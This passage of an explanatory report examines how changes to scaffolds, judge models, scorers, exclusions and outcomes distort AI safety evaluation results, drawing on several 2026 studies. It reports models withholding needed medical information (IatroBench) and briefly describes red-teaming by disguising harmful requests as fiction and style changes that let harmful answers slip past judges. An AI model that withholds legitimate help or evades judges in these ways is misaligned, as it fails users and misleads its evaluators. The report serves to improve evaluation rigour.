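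Gringras found two more faults while testing commercial agent frameworks. One scorer looked for a single capital letter as the answer, so it read the "I" in "I can determine that" as option I. This created a 48-point gap between two frameworks, which shrank to 15 points after he fixed the scorer. In the other case, the software left out the answer options, and no model chose "unknown" on BBQ, which looked like a large increase in bias. He found both faults by reading the raw prompts and answers. Rerunning the statistics in hundreds of ways had not exposed the scorer fault, because every analysis used the same wrong scores.

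### Replaced questions and other deviations

The mislabelled sycophancy questions that Gringras had to replace came from the wrong part of a collection of evaluations by Anthropic. One asked whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. He replaced them with 500 questions from the collection's sycophancy section, in which a user expresses a strong opinion and the model has to choose whether to agree. The addendum that introduced the new questions counts as an amendment if he filed it before seeing any answers to them.

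Replacing the questions changed the conclusion. On the old questions, no scaffold significantly lowered any model's score, so if they had kept their original label, they would have suggested that scaffolds don't make models more sycophantic. The new questions revealed the 16.8-point fall for Opus. A rule against changing registered items would have led to a falsely reassuring result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends numbering the versions of an evaluation, with a new major number when the design changes significantly. This would at least stop readers from confusing scores on the two sets.

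The paper has a table of nine deviations from the registration, but the replaced questions are not in it. They appear in the description of the datasets. A reader who went straight to the table would miss the change that did most to alter what the study measured. Four of the nine entries are marked as resolved, among them the return to the model judge. The other five are still in force:

- Gringras added a sixth model, Mistral Large 2.
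- He replaced the registered statistical model with a simpler regression.
- He ran 18 main and 384 exploratory variants of the analysis instead of the planned 1,000 to 2,000.
- He based the main results on short prompts only.
- A configuration error limited scaffolded answers to 1,024 tokens instead of 2,048.

The token limit is the most worrying of these changes, since it could make scaffolds look worse than they are. It also affected some models more than others. On the refusal benchmark, the last call reached at least 1,000 tokens in 42 percent of Gemini's logged answers but in fewer than 2 percent of GPT-5.2's. When Gringras removed Gemini from the data, the average fall under ReAct halved from 0.8 to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant. The fall under map-reduce is more reliable, because it came from other models, while Gemini's score rose slightly.

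His second phase also departed from its protocol, which called for a fresh sample of questions. All 600 questions he used had already appeared in the main study. He did not run the registered tests either, and he presents the results on prompt wording as descriptive. They are still good evidence that wording matters for those questions, but weaker evidence that the pattern would recur on new ones.

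### How the figures changed between versions

The first version of Gringras's paper is dated 23 February 2026, and the October version corrects it in several places. The table compares the October figures with those on his February project page and in his post.

| Figure | Early 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 62,808 | 60,112 |
| Fall under map-reduce | 7.3 points | 7.3 points |
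| Odds of a safe answer under map-reduce, relative to direct use | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Reliability of an overall safety ranking (0 to 1) | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Share of the map-reduce fall put down to format | 40–89% | No estimate |
| BBQ score in multiple choice | 83.0% | 94.3% |
| Gain on BBQ from open answers | 16.2 points | 4.8 points |

According to the paper, the number of runs fell because Gringras excluded 2,000 that the wrong Gemini model had answered, 66 whose stored prompt belonged to another question, 625 with empty answers, and 5 that the judge could not score. These exclusions also changed the reliability estimate, which is still 0.00 when calculated on the full data. Neither estimate is precise, although the post had treated the zero as conclusive. The interval around the new one runs from 0 to 0.88, so the study can't show whether an overall safety score is useless or quite reliable.

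Gringras also withdrew his estimate of how much of the map-reduce fall was due to format. He now says that his comparisons cannot separate the effect of format from other effects. He gives no reason for the change in the BBQ score, which cut the reported effect of format on that benchmark by more than two thirds. The other figures in the comparison of formats stayed exactly the same, so the cause was probably a fault specific to the multiple-choice BBQ answers.

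The post called the format experiment preregistered and confirmatory and said it had survived 18 attempts to falsify it. The October version of the paper classes it as exploratory, with a design fixed before data collection, and no longer gives a total of checks passed. In a February policy brief, Gringras described scaffold effects as "bidirectional and predictable", but effects are hard to call predictable when the same scaffold makes one model more sycophantic and another less so.

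The fall under map-reduce remained after all of these corrections. It also remains when Opus is excluded, though it shrinks to 5.6 points and the small effects of the other two scaffolds are no longer statistically significant. That check matters because Gringras built the test software largely with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Excluding its scores does not undo any choices about prompt format or how answers were read that suited Opus, and he accepts that only an independent replication could settle this. He is also the sole author, and the study covers bias, truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy in models available in February 2026. It did not test dangerous abilities, so the effect of a change of format or scaffold on a cyberattack score could be different.

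### Bridging runs

Evaluators who know about a change can measure its effect with a bridging run, in which they test under both the old and new conditions. Suppose the team in the 100-task example replaces its scaffold after 60 tasks. It could draw a random sample from all 100 tasks, run the same model on them several times with each scaffold, and compare the success rates. Everything else has to stay the same. The International Network advises that scoring in particular should always be comparable, because otherwise a difference in results may come from the scorer.

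The team should decide on the sample and the acceptable difference before looking at any results. If the two scaffolds give equivalent results, the team can combine the first 60 tasks with the last 40. Otherwise, it can rerun the first 60 with the new scaffold or report the two parts separately.

The difference measured in a bridging run is evidence only about the model that took part, and using it to correct other models' scores could make them less accurate. In Gringras's results, Opus lost 16.8 points on sycophancy under map-reduce, but adding those points to Llama 4's score would move it further from its result in direct use. A bridging run also has to happen while both conditions still exist, which may mean before a provider withdraws the old version of a model.

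His experiment with restored answer options shows that such runs can also help find a cause. He tested direct use, map-reduce, and map-reduce with the options restored on the same questions to measure how much of the loss this one repair recovered. With 200 questions, however, some estimates were imprecise. GPT-5.2 recovered 40 percent of its loss, with a confidence interval from about 4 to 67 percent.

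### Equivalence testing and sample size

A bridging run may find no significant difference only because it was too small to detect one. An equivalence test requires evaluators to rule out any difference larger than a margin they chose beforehand. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level. With a margin of 2 points, one tests whether the data rule out a fall of 2 points or more, and the other does the same for a rise. Both succeed if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2.

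A difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter. Gringras found a significant fall of 0.8 points under ReAct, with a 90 percent interval from −1.2 to −0.3. The effect is probably real, but it is below the 2-point threshold he had set for the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision.

The number of runs needed is often larger than people expect. If both conditions have a pass rate p and n independent runs, the 90 percent interval extends this far on either side of the observed difference:

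1.645 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

For a pass rate of 70 percent and a margin of 2 points, this gives about 2,800 runs per condition if the observed difference is exactly zero. Chance will usually produce some difference even when the conditions are identical, so a team that stopped at 2,800 would nearly always fail the test. To have an 80 percent chance of passing when there is no true difference, the team would need about 9,000 runs per condition. With a margin of 5 points, about 1,400 would be enough.

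Running the same questions under both conditions reduces these numbers, because a question that is easy under one condition tends to be easy under the other. For ReAct, Gringras's interval was 0.9 points wide when he accounted for the shared questions and 1.7 points wide when he treated the runs as independent. Halving an interval's width by adding runs would take roughly four times as many.

The right margin depends on the claim. A change of 2 points matters little when a model passes 70 percent of the time, but if it does something dangerous in 1 percent of runs, a rise of 2 points triples the rate. Developers also tend to care more about changes in one direction. To show that a change has not made a model more dangerous, they need only the test that rules out a rise larger than the margin.

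### Testing one version and releasing another

Developers often keep training a model while evaluators test it, so a safety claim about the released model may be based on tests of an earlier version.

Gringras accidentally sent all 2,000 of his sycophancy runs for Gemini 3 Pro to the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, which distorted his results. His post reported that "Gemini" gave non-sycophantic answers only 6.0 percent of the time, the lowest rate of the six models, and that all three scaffolds reduced sycophancy on average, by 2.1 to 2.5 points. After he excluded the misdirected runs, the average rate of non-sycophantic answers in direct use rose from 29.2 to 33.8 percent, and only the multi-agent scaffold still showed a significant improvement.

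The exclusion left him with no sycophancy results for Gemini 3 Pro. This was correct, since he had no evidence that the two versions behave alike. But Gemini's overall score now covers only three benchmarks and omits the one on which models do worst. Its score of 89.6 percent in direct use therefore does not show that it is safer than Opus, whose 85.2 percent summarises a different set of questions.

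Before applying a test result to a released version, a developer needs to establish what changed between the tested version and the released one, which the model's name alone does not show. The International Network tells evaluators to record the version and the provider, because providers can serve the same underlying model with different context lengths or at lower numerical precision, which can change its abilities. If the developer can show that the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the serving settings are identical, the result applies directly. The Network also recommends a small check against published scores to detect a badly served model.

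If the weights differ between versions, a list of changes is useful but does not establish whether the results still apply. A developer might argue that the extra training only taught the model to refuse more requests, so its ability to carry out cyberattacks cannot have risen, but this argument requires evidence that the training had no other effects. Evaluators can test it with a bridging run on both versions. They should also repeat the elicitation for the new version, because prompts tuned to the old one may not show the new version's full ability.

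For the 100-task test, the developer might do better to rerun the whole test on the released model. The older version solved 14 tasks and the pass mark is 20, so a bridging run has to rule out a rise of 6 points. With 100 independent runs on each version and no observed difference, the 90 percent interval would extend about 8 points either side of zero. The developer would need at least 180 runs per version to narrow that to 6 points, which is more work than running the 100 tasks again. Bridging makes more sense when the original evaluation took experts several weeks and a quicker set of tasks can show whether the relevant ability has changed.

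Safeguards can also differ between versions. Evaluators sometimes test a model with its filters switched off to see what it can do. The results can support a claim about the released model's abilities if the underlying model stays the same, but they provide no evidence that the filters work. The Network therefore asks evaluators to record whether safeguards were on and why.

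## Changes to the people or models that run and score the test

Changing who runs a test or marks the answers can change the score, even if the model, prompts and questions stay the same. In the 100-task example, a scorer fell ill after 40 tasks and a model judge took over. A substitute may be worse at recognising a solved task, or stricter about what counts as one. It may be less independent, for instance if it comes from the company whose model is being tested. It may also be able to identify which system produced each answer, which can bias a comparison.

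| Change | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|
| A less skilled tester takes over the attacks on a model | The claim that the model resists attack |
| A stricter or more lenient scorer takes over | Any comparison with a fixed pass mark or with earlier scores |
| A more careless scorer takes over | Rates of rare behaviour, which random errors tend to inflate |
| The scorer learns which system produced each answer | Comparisons between systems |
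| One of two scorers settles their disagreements | The claim that the labels rest on two independent readings |

### Testers and red-teamers

A red-teamer tries to make a model misbehave, for example by disguising a harmful request as fiction. Suppose an expert red-teamer finds five ways past a model's safeguards in one week, and a novice finds none in the next. The novice's result is weak evidence that no other gaps exist. The problem is worse if the expert attacked an old version of the model and the novice attacked a new one, because the new version will look safer even if it isn't. To find out whether it is safer, the novice would have to attack the old version too, without seeing the expert's notes.

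A new red-teamer can also affect the scoring, because model judges make more mistakes on some kinds of attack than on others. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared such judges' verdicts with 6,442 human-verified labels. On average, the judges did slightly better than chance, and they overestimated how often attacks succeeded. A red-teamer who favours attacks that produce alarming but useless answers could therefore appear more successful than a colleague who extracts usable instructions.

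### Strictness and random disagreement

Suppose two scorers read the same 100 answers. The first marks 9 unsafe, and the second disagrees with the first about 8 answers. If the second scorer marks 4 of those 8 safe and 4 unsafe, the unsafe rate stays at 9 percent. If the second scorer marks all 8 unsafe, the rate rises to 17 percent.

The scorers agree on 92 percent of the answers in both cases. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is 0.51 in the first case and 0.65 in the second, so it is higher in the case where changing the scorer nearly doubled the unsafe rate. To show that a substitution was harmless, a team has to report how many disagreements went each way as well as the level of agreement.

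Random scoring errors don't always cancel out. When unsafe answers are rare, a careless scorer tends to mark more safe answers as unsafe than unsafe answers as safe, which raises the reported rate. If 7 percent of answers are unsafe and the scorer misjudges 2 percent of all answers at random, the reported rate will be about 8.7 percent on average. That could push a model over a limit of 8 percent.

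Rescoring the same answers with the same judge shows how much the scores vary at random, and rescoring them with a different judge shows how much the judges differ in strictness. *MLIRBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about compilers, did both with 900 stored answers from nine models. When the original judge scored the answers again, no model's average moved by more than 1.15 points on a 100-point scale. A different judge raised every model's average, by 1.21 to 6.67 points. The top three models kept their order, but the increase varied by more than 5 points between models, enough to change a close comparison.

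A judge's correlation with human scores can fail to show how strict the judge is, because adding 50 points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 model judges score student essays. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Averaging several scores from one judge made the result more stable but did not correct the judge's strictness.

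### Effects on safety scores

Rewording a judge model's instructions can change how strictly it judges, even if the model stays the same. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) collected answers from six models to 400 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge them using 12 differently worded prompts that shared one definition of harm. The share of answers marked harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent for DeepSeek V3 and from 3.9 to 17.7 percent for Kimi K2.5. The wording alone would therefore determine whether Kimi K2.5 met a limit of 8 percent.

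Most of this variation came from copyright requests, where the harmful share varied by 39.6 points, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime. The effect may therefore be much smaller in evaluations of dangerous abilities, though a difference of 4 points can still move a model's score across a limit.

Zhang also compared judge models. GLM-5 was probably more lenient than Sonnet, even though it marked 14.2 percent of answers harmful, against 7.9 percent for Sonnet and 8.6 percent for MiniMax M2. GLM-5 received only the third wording of each prompt, and Sonnet was strictest with that wording. Sonnet's rates for the same prompts average about 17 percent. Zhang acknowledges that the design mixes the effects of judge and wording.

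A change of scorer can also reverse a ranking, as Gringras found with his keyword scorer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites an attack whose measured success rate was 24 percent against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based scorer. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 and 36 percent.

None of these comparisons shows which scorer was right. To find out, evaluators need reliable human labels on a sample of the answers. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) proposes that evaluators report, among other things, how many unsafe answers a judge catches, how many safe answers to risky questions it wrongly flags, and how they treat disputed answers.

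### Blinding and independence

A scorer who expects a new model to be safer may mark its borderline answers as safe. Blinding prevents this by hiding which system produced each answer. If a new scorer takes over partway through a comparison and can see the systems' names, the remaining scores lose that protection. Mixing the systems' answers in random order also helps, because a scorer who becomes stricter over time will then affect all the systems about equally.

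Hiding the models' names from the judge may not be enough, since the style of an answer can affect its score. Zhang cites work in which small changes of style raised judges' miss rate for harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points. A model judge may also favour answers from models related to it. In Zhang's main experiment, Sonnet scored its own answers as well as those of five other models. This is a reason for caution about Sonnet's place in the ranking, but it doesn't undermine the finding that wording matters.

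Independence also matters when scorers disagree. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Misha Salahshoor independently labelled a sample of academic papers that test AI models, partly to estimate how many abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general from tests of particular models. Their protocol assigned disagreements to an independent third reviewer. Instead, a language model settled 166 disagreements across six questions, applying the coding rules under the direction of Gringras, one of the two coders.

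A second coder is meant to catch the first one's mistakes and habits, but this check is weaker if the first coder also directs how their disagreements are settled. The estimated share of abstracts that generalise about AI is 52.5 percent with the settled labels, 50.2 percent with one coder's labels and 58.6 percent with the other's. The claim that about half or more of the abstracts generalise therefore holds with all three sets of labels. The exact figure is less certain than its 95 percent interval of 47.3 to 57.9 suggests, since one coder's own figure lies outside it. The paper does not identify which figure belongs to which coder. The protocol called for depositing the log of decisions, but readers have to request it, so they cannot easily check whether the settled labels favoured Gringras's. The reported rise in such abstracts over time is not affected, because the main estimate of the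 trend does not use the settled labels.

The coders also labelled the main model each paper evaluated, but agreed less often than the protocol required. They then returned to the registered definition, the most capable model in the paper, and used software to apply it to lists of models extracted from the abstracts. This revision lacks the required two-coder validation, and the existing labels could not be used for this because each coder had recorded only one model per paper.

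In unregistered checks, lists extracted by different language models nearly always led to the same choice, with kappas of about 0.88 to 0.92, but agreement with the settled human labels was only 0.63. So the rule is repeatable, but it often picks a different model from the one the coders considered central. In the human-labelled sample, the typical paper's model scored 9.75 points below the best available on a capability index when the rule chose the model, and 12.63 points below when the coders chose it. Papers test outdated models by either measure, but the size of the gap depends on the unvalidated rule.

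The same study also replaced the language model that read all the abstracts, for reasons of cost and coverage, and this probably improved the study. The new model agreed better with the settled labels on whether a conclusion was about AI in general (0.72, compared with 0.48 for the registered model).

### New versions of a model judge

Sunkavalli studied what happens when a provider updates a model used as a judge. His judges came from four companies and scored 977 Portuguese and 1,400 English essays, each at least three times. They included five pairs of older and newer models, and every update changed the average score on the Portuguese essays by more than chance would explain.

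| Update | Change in average score (scale of 0 to 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Two of the updates made the judge more lenient and three made it stricter, so a team cannot assume which way an update will shift the scores. Sunkavalli had predicted that updates would change strictness but not agreement with human scores, but agreement changed clearly in four of the five cases. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so the platform's software may have caused some of the changes. He calls the study preregistered, but he kept the dated protocol in version control that he ran himself and uploaded a public copy only after collecting the data, so outsiders cannot verify the date.

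Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ruled out changes by a provider by downloading fixed versions of three judge families. The judges scored up to 348 machine-learning research proposals. Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for a proposal with a simple model:

score = g(w · z + b)

Here z stands for the judge's assessments of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty, and w for the weight it gives each of them. The constant b raises or lowers the total, and g converts the total into a score. An update can change any of these parts:

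- If b changes, all scores move together and the team can recalibrate them.
- If w changes, some proposals swap places. No conversion of the old scores can reproduce the new order, so the team has to score everything again.
- If g becomes flat, the judge gives nearly everything the same score and the team should not use it.

The update from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 was mostly a change of the first kind, towards leniency. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of proposals the same score, although its predecessor had not. It still wrote specific reasons for each score, so spot checks of its explanations would have found nothing wrong. A safety judge with this fault might mark every answer safe, and the team could wrongly conclude that the tested model was safe.

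Zhang and Yang propose testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before it scores anything important. They set the thresholds for this check after seeing much of their data, though its diagnoses then fit two later pairs of judges. The items must also resemble the material the judge will score. The updated Gemma judge looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on a specially built set but only 0.11 stricter on ordinary proposals, and Mistral's fault did not appear when the same judge reviewed code.

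### Detecting an unannounced change

Some providers return a code, called a fingerprint, that identifies the set-up that produced each answer. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) checked the fingerprint on every call in its main experiment, and warns that without a fingerprint, the set-up could change unnoticed even if the model name stays the same.

Another method is to keep a set of answers with human labels and have the judge rescore some of them throughout the test. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses such a set to tell whether the judge or the system under test has changed. The stored answers never change, so a lasting shift in their scores suggests that the judge has. The method works like a series of bets against the assumption that nothing has changed. In the simplest version, the stake starts at 1, and if the assumption is true, the chance of the stake ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent,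 however often the team checks. Running an ordinary significance test after every new score gave a false alarm on 75 percent of streams in which nothing had changed.

Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, and the method detected the change in all 60 runs without attributing it to the system under test. When a stricter scoring prompt contaminated the main results, the method identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs and in all 240 runs on a second task.

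Evaluators who find that a judge has changed must still decide whether to accept the new one. In *ROSE* (2026), a scoring method for database queries, a new judge replaces the old one only if it agrees better with experts on all four measures, and the old scores keep the old judge's label. The label is necessary even when the new judge is better, because a pass mark set for one judge may be too strict or too lenient for another.

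### A judge withdrawn during a study

Sunkavalli also lost a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, during data collection. Every judge was to score the same 12 check essays at the start, middle and end so that he could spot changes. After the Portuguese essays and before the English ones, the provider restricted access to the model, and it refused all 12. The protocol required him to stop and discard data if a judge's scores on these essays shifted, but losing access did not trigger that rule.

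He kept Sonnet 4's complete Portuguese scores, reported no English scores for it and did not replace it. The protocol had already ruled out replacing judges in the version comparisons, so he did not make that choice after seeing the results. He also reported the version analysis with and without Sonnet 4. All five updates changed strictness when it was included, and all four did when it was excluded, so the finding doesn't depend on the withdrawn judge.

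There is little evidence that Sonnet 4 behaved consistently throughout the period when its data was collected. It completed only one check, less than three minutes before its last Portuguese score. Without an earlier check for comparison, that result cannot show that the judge behaved the same way from the start, and Sunkavalli acknowledges that it covers only the end of the period. Sonnet 4 also missed the test for memorised essays because the provider cut off access before he ran it.

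This solution worked because 11 other judges remained. A safety evaluation with a single judge may need a substitute to finish at all.

### A correction that reverses the verdict

Suppose a safety test has 500 answers and the protocol allows at most 8 percent to be unsafe. One judge model scores 300 answers before its provider announces that the model will be withdrawn, and a new judge scores the other 200. Together they mark 45 answers unsafe, or 9 percent, so the tested model fails. The team suspects that the new judge is stricter, so it has both judges score the same 100 randomly drawn answers while both are available.

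The judges disagree on eight of the 100 answers they both scored. The new judge alone marks six of them unsafe, and the old judge alone marks two. The new judge therefore marks a net four more answers unsafe per 100, or eight extra among the 200 it scored. Subtracting those eight leaves 37 unsafe answers, or 7.4 percent, and the model passes.

But the correction rests on only eight disagreements. If b answers are unsafe only to the new judge and c only to the old one, among m answers that both scored, the shift is (b − c)/m and its standard error is:

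√(b + c − (b − c)²/m) / m

With eight disagreements in 100 cases, split 6 to 2, the standard error of the shift is 2.8 points. The 95 percent interval runs from about −1.5 to +9.5 points, which corresponds to a corrected count between 26 and 48. The model passes if the true shift is at least 2.5 points, and we can't tell from these data whether it is. Two equally strict judges would split eight disagreements at least this unevenly about 29 percent of the time.

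A somewhat larger overlap wouldn't help much. If the same pattern continued, the team would need about 1,340 answers scored by both judges to rule out a shift below 2.5 points, and the test has only 500. The team would do better to have the old judge score all 200 remaining answers while it is still available, which removes the need for a correction. If the old judge is no longer available, the new one can score the other 300. That makes the scoring consistent, but the team would need human labels to decide whether 8 percent is still the right limit under the new judge.

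A correction made only after a failure favours the developer, because a team whose model had passed at 7 percent might never have asked whether the new judge was too lenient. The protocol should state beforehand when the team will correct for a change of judge and how large the overlap must be. Here the developer cannot claim that the model meets the limit, but the mixed score of 9.0 percent doesn't show that it would have failed under the original judge.

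## Changes to the schedule, exclusions, analysis and pass mark

Even if a team keeps the model, questions and scorers as planned, it can change the outcome of a test by choosing when to test and when to stop, which runs to count, how to analyse them, and what score to treat as a pass. Protocols fix these choices in advance because people who make them later often know which option would suit them.

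### Late tests and early stops

A testing schedule ensures that evaluators have results before anyone makes decisions that depend on them, and it limits how much a model can improve between tests. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days later than its safety policy required, and that standard elicitation techniques might have slightly improved performance on some tests. It judged the added risk to be minimal. That judgment is easy to accept for the delay, as long as Anthropic made no decision in those three days that depended on the results. It needs more evidence for the weaker elicitation, because a score far below the threshold is reassuring only if someone estimates how much the missing techniques would have added.

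Suppose the developer in the 100-task example releases its model on Monday and runs the test on Thursday. A score of 14 still supports the claim that the model is below the threshold. But the test could not have prevented the release, and anyone grading a borderline task knows that a high score would mean withdrawing a released model.

Fixing the number of runs in advance prevents a team from stopping when the results happen to suit it. If a team checks for an effect at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, its risk of a false finding rises from 5 percent to about 14 percent. Some early stops don't affect the decision. In a 100-task evaluation with a pass mark of 20, the team can stop if the model has solved only 8 of the first 90 tasks, because it can no longer pass. But if the model has solved 9 of the first 60, the team can't stop just because that rate projects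 to a score of 15, since the model could still reach 20 in the remaining 40 tasks.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether model judges notice when an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. In an early case study, they set a cutoff time for the runs before anyone had read a test result. They ran the most important comparisons first and planned to report any unfinished comparison as not run. Every planned run finished, but if some had not, the rule would have stopped them from choosing which partial results to keep.

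In their main study, Shah and colleagues gave judges a record of which internet standards had replaced which, with half the links removed. All four judges missed replaced documents that they had caught without the record. After seeing these results for three of the judges, the researchers decided to repeat the comparison with a different random selection of removed links, and they set the tests before the new runs. All four judges again did worse with the record. Because half the removed links were the same both times, the researchers describe the repeat as a check on the selection of links, not an independent replication.

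### Empty answers and repeated questions

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether models withhold medical information that a user needs. It has 60 scenarios, such as a patient who is running out of a sedative and cannot get an appointment. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each answer for omission harm from 0 (a workable way forward) to 4 (no engagement at all). The first hypothesis was that every model's median omission harm would exceed 0.5. The median exceeded 0.5 for all six models in the analysis that Gringras ran, but for only five when he applied two rules from his registration.

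| | Registered rules | Analysis used |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | Average for each scenario | Each answer |
| Empty answers | Excluded | Scored 4 |
| Models that met the hypothesis | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| p-value for GPT-5.2 | 0.08 | 0.00003 |

Averaging by scenario prevents repeated answers to the same question from counting as independent evidence. For GPT-5.2, 90 of the 125 scores came from 18 scenarios, each run five times. If a model handles one scenario badly, it will probably do so in all five runs, so counting the runs separately would overstate the evidence.

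Excluding empty answers keeps technical failures out of a measure of harm. In the main run, GPT-5.2 returned 86 empty answers out of 600, and 85 of them used the full 2,048-token limit. The model may have run out of tokens before writing anything visible, or a filter may have removed the text. Gringras cannot tell which, because he did not record why the answers ended. Excluding the 18 empty answers in the scored data lowers GPT-5.2's average omission harm from 1.13 to 0.64.

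The exclusion also reverses another result. Some scenarios came in pairs, one worded as a patient's question and the other as a doctor's. GPT-5.2 withheld more from doctors, by 0.52 points, when empty answers were included, but more from patients, by 0.41 points, when they were excluded.

Scoring empty answers as harmful is defensible if the claim is about what users received under these settings, because an empty answer doesn't help someone in an emergency. It is much harder to defend if the claim is that the model deliberately withholds information. Excluding empty answers doesn't make the comparison fair either. In the paired scenarios of the main run, 73 of 220 answers to doctors were empty and none of the 220 answers to patients were, so the exclusion removes only answers to doctors, and the doctors' questions that remain may be the easier ones. A bridging run with a higher token limit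 would help more than either rule.

### Excluded participants

Exclusions can also change results when they affect both groups almost equally. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet with or without language models. Over eight weeks, they used harmless materials to work on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

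The main analysis counted everyone in their assigned group, including people who dropped out. This protects the comparison if the reasons for leaving differ between groups, for example if struggling participants give up sooner without a model to help them. A planned supporting analysis included only the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

Exclusions changed whether the result for growing cells was statistically significant. In the main analysis, 53 of 77 people with language models succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 without them, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.059). The supporting analysis excluded two successes and 11 failures from the first group, and two successes and 10 failures from the second. That left 51 successes out of 64 and 40 out of 64, a significant difference (p = 0.025). Removing the failures widened the gap from about 14 percentage points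 to 17.

Hong and colleagues planned both analyses, so neither was a departure. However, they state in their discussion that access to language models improved performance on this task, which is a stronger claim than the main analysis supports. The claim relies on the smaller group and on an exploratory finding that people with language models succeeded about six days sooner, and they did not correct for testing several tasks.

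### Pilot data in the final analysis

The registration for *IatroBench* excluded pilot data from the main analyses and required Claude Opus 4.6 to score every main-run answer. The model produced 785 scores, but 540 of them came from a pilot, so it scored only 245 of the 3,600 main-run answers. Gringras discloses this as a deviation.

Keeping pilot data out of the analysis prevents a team from using the same data to design a test and to confirm its hypothesis. Gringras kept scenarios that triggered cautious behaviour in at least four models during piloting. Some scenarios will have met that threshold partly by chance, and fresh answers to them would tend to show a smaller effect. If the pilot data he reused helped guide this selection, his estimates may be too high.

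One finding can be compared directly between the pilot and the main run. In the pilot, Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper judge, found no omission harm in 84.4 percent of the answers that Claude Opus had marked as harmful. In the main run the figure was 90.6 percent, so the finding doesn't depend on the pilot.

The result for the first hypothesis is less clear for GPT-5.2. The p-value of 0.08 was calculated under the registered rules on averaging and empty answers, but it still includes pilot scores. Applying the same test to the 32 non-empty main-run scores in the published results gives a p-value of about 0.04. Whether the model passes at the 5 percent level therefore depends on which scores are counted. Neither figure is the registered result, which would have required scores for the whole main run.

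Gemini 3 Flash did score the whole main run. In its scores, five models (without GPT-5.2) gave patients less than doctors by an average of 0.22 points, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.36. The average gap in the Claude Opus scores was 0.38. The average finding therefore holds in fresh data, but the pattern across models changes. Claude Opus's own gap was 0.65 points in the Claude Opus scores, the largest of the five, but only 0.06 in the Gemini 3 Flash scores, where most of the average came from Llama 4. The scorer and the data both differ between these figures, so they can't show how much of the change is due to the pilot.

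Shah and colleagues handled a similar problem better. Their first analysis reused judges' replies from a pilot wherever the prompts were identical. They then requested all those replies again, which changed the scores of 0 to 12 of each judge's 1,152 items and did not change any conclusion. Replacing the reused data in this way is the most convincing repair when new runs are cheap.

### Switched outcomes

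A study's primary outcome is the one its designers choose in advance as the main test of their hypothesis. Naming it prevents outcome switching, in which they measure many things and present whichever looks best as the main result. With outcome switching, the risk of a false finding grows with the number of outcomes measured, as it does with the number of analyses run. In a safety evaluation, a developer might register a test of whether a model can complete an attack, find that it often can, and lead the report with how often defenders detected the attack.

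Adding an outcome can have a milder version of the same effect. Gringras registered a separate test for each model of whether it gives patients less than doctors. After correction for multiple tests, three of the five models showed a significant gap. He then added a test of the average across models, which gave p = 0.003, and reported it in the abstract. The added test is useful but broader, and it could be significant even if some models showed no gap. He labels it as an addition, so readers can go back to the registered result.

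In the biology trial, the registered primary outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 without (6.6 percent), so language models did not measurably help people to finish (p = 0.759).

That result is weak evidence that models provide no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent, but the real rates were far lower. They calculate that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to models more than doubling it.

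Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate uses more of the data than the primary test, and four versions of the model gave broadly similar combined results. But Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing that the planned one was uninformative. The estimate is also for a hypothetical further task, based on only five real ones, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

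The two results are compatible because they answer different questions and both intervals are wide. The primary result is confirmatory and supports the claim that the trial did not show an improvement in completing the core tasks, but it does not prove that the model is harmless. The estimate of 1.42 is a hypothesis for the next trial to test, not proof that models make novices 42 percent more likely to succeed.

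For a safety decision, the upper end of the interval matters more than the estimate. Hong and colleagues say their analysis probably rules out an average effect above about 2.6 times. This bound depends on the post-hoc model, and they had not registered it as a margin for declaring the risk acceptable. It also applies to novices using models from mid-2025, and they warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

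### Altered analyses

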